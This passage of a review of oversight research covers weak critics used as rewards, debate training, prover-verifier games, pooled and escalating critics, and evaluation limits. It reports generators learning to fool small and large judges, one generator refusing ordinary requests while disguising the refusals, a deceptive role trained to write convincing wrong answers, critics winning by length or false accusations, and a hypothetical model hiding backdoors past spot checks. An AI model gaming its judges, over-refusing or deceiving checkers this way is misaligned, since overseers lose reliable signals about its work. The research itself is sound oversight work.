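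A test on fixed answers is a poor way to choose a critic for training. Among the same critics, those that reasoned first agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed set of stories. But when used as a source of rewards, they led to a lower peak in seven of eight comparisons with critics that answered directly. The two kinds of critic were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

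### Mistakes that also convince larger models

If a generator learned only the quirks of its own critic, a larger model could spot the problem afterwards. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou who led the 15-model grid) tested this by training Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The generator had to answer school maths problems without working through them first, which kept its accuracy low. After training, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

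Larger models also accepted a higher share of the generator's wrong answers after it was trained. The share rose from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is from another model family.

Zhou also gives an exact formula for how far a critic overstates accuracy. In the notation used earlier, where *p* is the generator's accuracy, *a* the critic's acceptance rate and *d* its detection rate:

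share accepted − share correct = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − *p*(1 − *a*)

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. The difference cannot exceed 1 − *p*, the generator's error rate, so there is much more room for exploitation on tasks that the generator often gets wrong than on those it usually gets right. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, accuracy before training was 76–88%, and the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points.

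The critic still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution while checking, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the generator's. Using the second procedure as the reward during training kept the critic from accepting wrong answers.

It worked because the critic could solve about 93% of these problems when allowed to reason, while the generator solved about 20% without reasoning. Committing first helps a critic much less if it can't solve the problem, because it then rejects nearly everything and the generator can't learn much from it.

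Liu and colleagues found that a generator trained with a small critic can also mislead the larger model used as the gold standard. Generators trained with 4B and 8B critics that reasoned before scoring kept improving according to that model, gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the output of an 8B Llama generator trained with the 4B critic, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and presenting the refusals in a way that misled automatic judges. On a public creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this generator's output above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

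A generator trained against a small critic can therefore learn to fool a much larger one. This casts some doubt on the other experiments that use a model as the gold standard, since a rising gold score can mean that the generator has learned to fool that model too. Experiments with answer keys don't have this weakness.

### Giving the weak judge a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used an answer key to measure progress, but not as a reward. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the experiment tests a judge that is weaker as well as smaller.

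When the judge saw only the solution, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers then had the same model play a critic that argued against each solution, and rewarded it when the judge rejected the solution. With this critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

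The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The judge's ability still mattered. When Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to very short responses, the generator learned to exploit it faster. Letting the generator reply to the critic made up for much of this, bringing accuracy close to that with the normal judge and no reply.

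The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won nearly every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. With the weakened judge, it often made false accusations, and the judge often accepted them. The researchers think the players in this kind of training will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

They also tried rewarding a critic when it led the judge to the verdict that matched the answer key. The critic quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, but it made slow progress in learning to convince a weak judge that a solution was wrong.

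### Training answers to be easier to check

All of these methods are meant to improve verdicts on whatever the generator writes. Another option is to train the generator to write answers that a weak critic can check. In Zhou's grid of 15 models, critics missed strong generators' errors partly because the surrounding reasoning was coherent. If a generator laid out its work so that mistakes stood out, the same critic could catch more of them.

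Ordinary training can make a model's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

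The researchers then trained the generator together with a much smaller critic. They measured size by the computing power used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and in the main experiment the critic had one-thousandth of the generator's. Each round had two stages:

1. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the generators of earlier rounds.
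2. A new generator learned to play two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that the critic would accept, and in the deceptive role it had to write wrong ones that the critic would accept.

The reward in the second stage depended on *s*, the critic's score for a solution minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- If *s* was zero or less, the reward was −1.
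- If *s* was positive and the solution suited the role, the reward was *s*.
- If *s* was positive and the solution didn't suit the role, the reward was −*s*.

Training penalized the generator, even in its helpful role, for any correct solution that the critic found no more convincing than average. In its deceptive role, the generator produced increasingly subtle mistakes for the critic to learn from in the next round.

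Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and much more often correct. They were still less accurate than those of the generator trained only for correct answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". Part of this gap may be avoidable, because the generator had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. A model could instead solve it in its own way and then write a separate explanation.

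As solutions became clearer to a small model, they thus became clearer to people too, which was not guaranteed. The deceptive solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The critic also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new generators solely to deceive it, and these needed more and more training to succeed against critics from later rounds. After the initial round, the researchers found no attack that could, within 8,000 training steps, fool a critic with one-hundredth of the generator's computing power, though attacks they didn't try might still work.

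Retraining the critic probably accounts for some of this. The 2022 formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If a developer splits a training distance *d* into *k* equal parts and uses a fresh critic for each, with the same *α* and *β* every time, the total gain is:

*k* × (*d*/*k*)[*α* − *β* log(*d*/*k*)] = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*)

The retraining adds *βd* log *k*, so it helps most when the critic is easy to exploit and the generator must move far from its starting point. But training each new critic requires reliable labels for the generator's latest answers.

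In these experiments, a critic much smaller than the generator worked better than one of equal size, but a critic could also be too small. Critics with between about one-thousandth and one-sixtieth of the generator's computing power gave similar results. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With a critic as large as the generator, the solutions were accurate but hard to check, and the critic didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a generator can predict the mistakes of a critic very similar to itself. They hadn't tuned the training for every size, so the limits on critic size are uncertain.

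Kirchner and colleagues needed to know which solutions were correct in order to assign the rewards. A supervisor would have to hope, as with Wu and Raghunathan's critics, that the skill carried over from solved problems to unsolved ones. An experiment on school maths alone couldn't test that. The supervisor would also need the generator to stay in its helpful role, because the same model has learned to write wrong answers that pass the critic's check.

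## Can several weak critics, or a few expert checks, close the gap?

Kirchner and colleagues could label every solution their generator wrote. A supervisor with only weak critics and a little expert time can't do that, but can combine the critics, send doubtful answers to a stronger check, or use a few expert labels to correct the critics' scores.

### Combining weak critics

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system that pools the scores of many imperfect critics. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 critics of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters scored them. The critics were reward models and chat models acting as judges. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions.

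| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect critic | 91.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, scored 86.7% with a single attempt.

Plain averaging barely helped because the critics varied so much in quality. Used alone, the best and worst critics differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a correct answer. Weaver gives the better critics more weight. Identifying them would normally take many labelled answers, but Weaver estimates each critic's quality mostly from how often the critics agree with one another.

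A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half the answers are correct, each critic is as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones, and the critics' errors are independent. Let *x* be twice a critic's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Then:

share of answers on which critics A and B agree = (1 + *x*ₐ*x*ᵦ) ÷ 2

If A agrees with B on 74% of answers and with C on 58%, and B agrees with C on 56%, the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *x*ₐ² = 0.64, so A is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C, without using any labels. With those accuracies, A is more likely to be right than wrong even when B and C both disagree with it.

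Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would give the same agreement rates, so the calculation has to assume that the critics are better than guessing. Weaver's version uses all pairs of critics at once to fit separate rates for correct and wrong answers. It also drops critics that seem uninformative, and uses labels for 1% of the questions to estimate how many answers are correct.

### When critics share a mistake

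The method fails when the critics' errors aren't independent. If B is replaced with a copy of C, the critic that is right 60% of the time, the two always agree with each other and agree with A on 58% of answers. The same formulas then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for A, so the pooled verdict follows the worst critic. Real critics are rarely exact copies, but any mistakes they share still raise their estimated accuracy, because the method infers accuracy from agreement.

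Shared mistakes also limit a simple vote. In the table below, every critic misses 30% of wrong answers. In the last column, 20% of wrong answers fool all the critics, and each critic independently misses one in eight of the others. (The numbers are invented.)

| Critics voting | Wrong answers missed, independent errors | Wrong answers missed, some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 21% |
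| 15 | 5% | 20% |

Adding critics removes the independent misses but not the shared 20%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from one critic to as many as 15 added up to 8.5 points, but each new critic added less, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard examples. Leading models from different developers also share many mistakes, so buying critics from several companies may not solve this problem.

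Even if critics err independently, a majority vote fails when most of them miss most wrong answers. In Zhou's grid, Qwen2.5-72B missed 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Five independent critics with that miss rate would miss 96% by majority vote. Treating even a few rejections as a warning would work better. If 15 such critics each accepted 95% of correct answers, rejecting any answer that at least two of them rejected would catch 75% of wrong answers and still accept 83% of correct ones. Pooling very weak critics could therefore help a lot if their errors are independent, but I know of no reason to expect that for a strong generator's most coherent mistakes.

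Weaver's largest critic had 72 billion parameters and its generator had 70 billion, so the critics were not especially weak by comparison. In a smaller version, with an 8B generator and critics of at most 8B, Weaver scored 70.0%. Choosing the most common answer scored 57.2% with the 8B generator and 71.6% with the 70B one. Neither experiment pairs small critics with a much larger generator. Weaver also did poorly on a set of olympiad-style problems where few of the candidate answers were correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored a refinement that groups questions by the share of answers that are correct, but a supervisor without an answer key couldn't measure that share.

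Running 33 critics on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a single model to predict Weaver's combined score. The model has about 400 million parameters, making it about 175 times smaller than the generator it checks. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by 99.97%. But the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the same benchmarks, so it may have learned what good answers to those kinds of question look like, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected of their verifiers.

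### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger check

A weak critic can also sort answers into those it can settle and those that need an expert. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out when it should do which. Suppose the critic gives each answer a score *w*, and that the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. If an expert check costs 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer costs *A* and rejecting a correct one costs *B*, the expected costs are:

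- **Ask the expert:** 1
- **Accept unchecked:** *A*(1 − *w*)
- **Reject unchecked:** *Bw*

Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss gives two thresholds. With *A* = 20 and *B* = 5, the system accepts answers scored above 0.95, rejects those below 0.2 and sends the rest to the expert.

Besides being calibrated, a useful critic must give many scores near 0 or 1, a property the researchers call sharpness. If a generator is right 70% of the time, a critic that scores every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but with these thresholds every answer goes to the expert.

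Real critics are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as the expert checks answers. The user sets targets for the share of wrong answers that may be accepted unchecked and the share of correct answers that may be rejected unchecked. Whenever the expert finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises if the answer's score was above it and falls slightly if not. With a 5% target, the upward step is 19 times the downward one, so the steps cancel out when one wrong answer in 20 scores above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way for correct answers.

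The algorithm also sends the expert a small random share of the cases where the critic is confident. Otherwise, a critic that gave high scores to everything would never be corrected. If that share is 5%, each of these checked cases counts 20 times as much when the algorithm adjusts the threshold, because it also represents 19 others that nobody checked.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates exceed their targets by no more than a margin that shrinks over time, regardless of the critic's quality or the source of the answers. The margin can be large at first. With 5% spot checks, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of 51 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and about 4 points after 100,000. In their experiments, the error rates settled near the targets much sooner than this worst-case formula guarantees.

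They tested the method on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat was the weak critic, and a program that knew the solution was the strong check. Using the strong check on every move solved 44.2% of puzzles, with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The method solved 43.1% with an average of 2.87, and using the weak critic alone solved 33.6%.

On the hardest maths problems in the test, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while using the strong check on every answer reached 63.5% with 2.8. The saving was smaller than on easier problems because the weak critic's scores separated correct answers from wrong ones less clearly. On easy problems, its average score was 0.90 for correct answers and 0.33 for wrong ones, but on the hardest problems the averages were 0.64 and 0.26.

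### A critic that is confidently wrong

DeepSeek-Chat at least became less certain on hard problems. But a critic that misses a coherent mistake may give the answer a high score, and then the thresholds won't send it to the expert. Spot checks will reveal that such mistakes are common, but not which unchecked answers contain them, so the algorithm can only raise the threshold and send more answers to the expert.

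Expert checks of the answers a critic accepts can use up most of the saving. For example, if a critic accepts 83% of a strong generator's wrong answers and can't identify which of its acceptances are doubtful, an expert has to examine 94% of everything it accepts to let no more than 5% of the wrong answers pass unchecked.

The guarantee also covers only the average. A 5% error rate could mean 1% on routine questions and 30% on difficult ones, because the thresholds depend only on the critic's score, not on the question. The guarantee limits how often errors pass but not how serious they are. A coding model that hid a backdoor in one program in 1,000 could stay well within a 5% target, and a 5% spot check would miss any particular backdoor 19 times out of 20.

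### How many labels can a weak judge save?

Supervisors also need to know how often a new generator is right overall. Experts can estimate this directly by labeling a random sample of its answers. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 680 labels. A small judge model could instead grade many thousands of answers, and experts would then label only enough to correct the judge's bias.

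If the judge's acceptance rate *a* and detection rate *d* are known, the correction is:

generator's accuracy = [share accepted − (1 − *d*)] ÷ (*a* + *d* − 1)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate method to build these rates into its estimate. A small denominator makes the estimate less reliable. With an acceptance rate of 95% and a detection rate of 17%, the denominator is only 0.12, so an error of 1 point in the share accepted becomes an error of about 8 points in the estimated accuracy.

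Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This limit holds even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. The proof assumes that the experts label a random sample and are always right.

Suppose the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. Let *p* be the generator's accuracy, and assume that answers the judge rejects are no more likely to be correct than the generator's answers overall.

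1. The judge is right about the correct answers it accepts and the wrong answers it rejects. The generator is right on all the correct answers, whether the judge accepts or rejects them. So if the judge is no more accurate than the generator, it must reject at least as many correct answers as wrong ones.
2. A rejected answer therefore still has at least a 50% chance of being correct, and an accepted one has at least as high a chance. Call this chance *π*.
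3. The uncertainty that remains after the verdict, measured as variance, is *π*(1 − *π*). Because *π* is at least ½, this is at least (1 − *π*)/2, which averages (1 − *p*)/2 over all answers.
4. Without the judge, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, so the share still needed is at least 1/(2*p*), which is never less than half.

For a generator that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 62.5% of the original labels, or about 430 instead of 680. Reaching it would require a judge that never accepts a wrong answer. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and catches 17% of wrong ones would save only 3% of the labels. The same judge would save 43% with a weaker generator that is right half the time, because it catches 68% of that generator's errors. Dorner and colleagues also found smaller savings in practice than their limit allows.

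The theorem doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the generator, as a good critic can be when checking is much easier than solving. It also assumes that the experts don't choose which answers to label. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of its answers, all of them correct. Half of the answers it rejects are also correct. If the experts label a random sample, this judge saves 44% of the labels. If they label only the rejected answers, it saves 89%, but they would first have to know that the accepted answers were all correct. With a strong generator, most of the errors are among the accepted answers.

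### Work without an answer key

Each of these remedies relies at some point on a person or program that can tell whether an answer is right. Much of the work people want to give advanced AI has no such check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and reported strong confidence. A model passes if it picks the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

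Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the other models scored as low as about 41%. Guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. For this estimate, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the one who set the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

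With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Models that were strong at other work didn't necessarily do well. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance.

A majority vote of fifteen judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right 79% of the time if their errors were independent, which is about the level of the researchers. But only one model reached 60%, and the models share a bias. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions, like the researchers', said not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested on this consideration, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question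 raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points. A method like Weaver's, which learns from agreement, could rate models as accurate because they share this bias.

Escalating to an expert is also less reassuring when experts disagree. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Sometimes one had misread the proposal, but more often they disagreed about how well a technique would work, or weighed importance and novelty differently. An online commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

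The labels are therefore not the true labels that Dorner's theorem assumes. If every pair has a better proposal and researchers err independently, 77% agreement means each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only 87% on the test, and a model that scored 60% would actually be right about 64% of the time. If the researchers share misconceptions, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and the data would not show this.

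At the rates Baig and colleagues give, producing even these imperfect labels took about 90 hours of researchers' time for scoring and discussion, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs.
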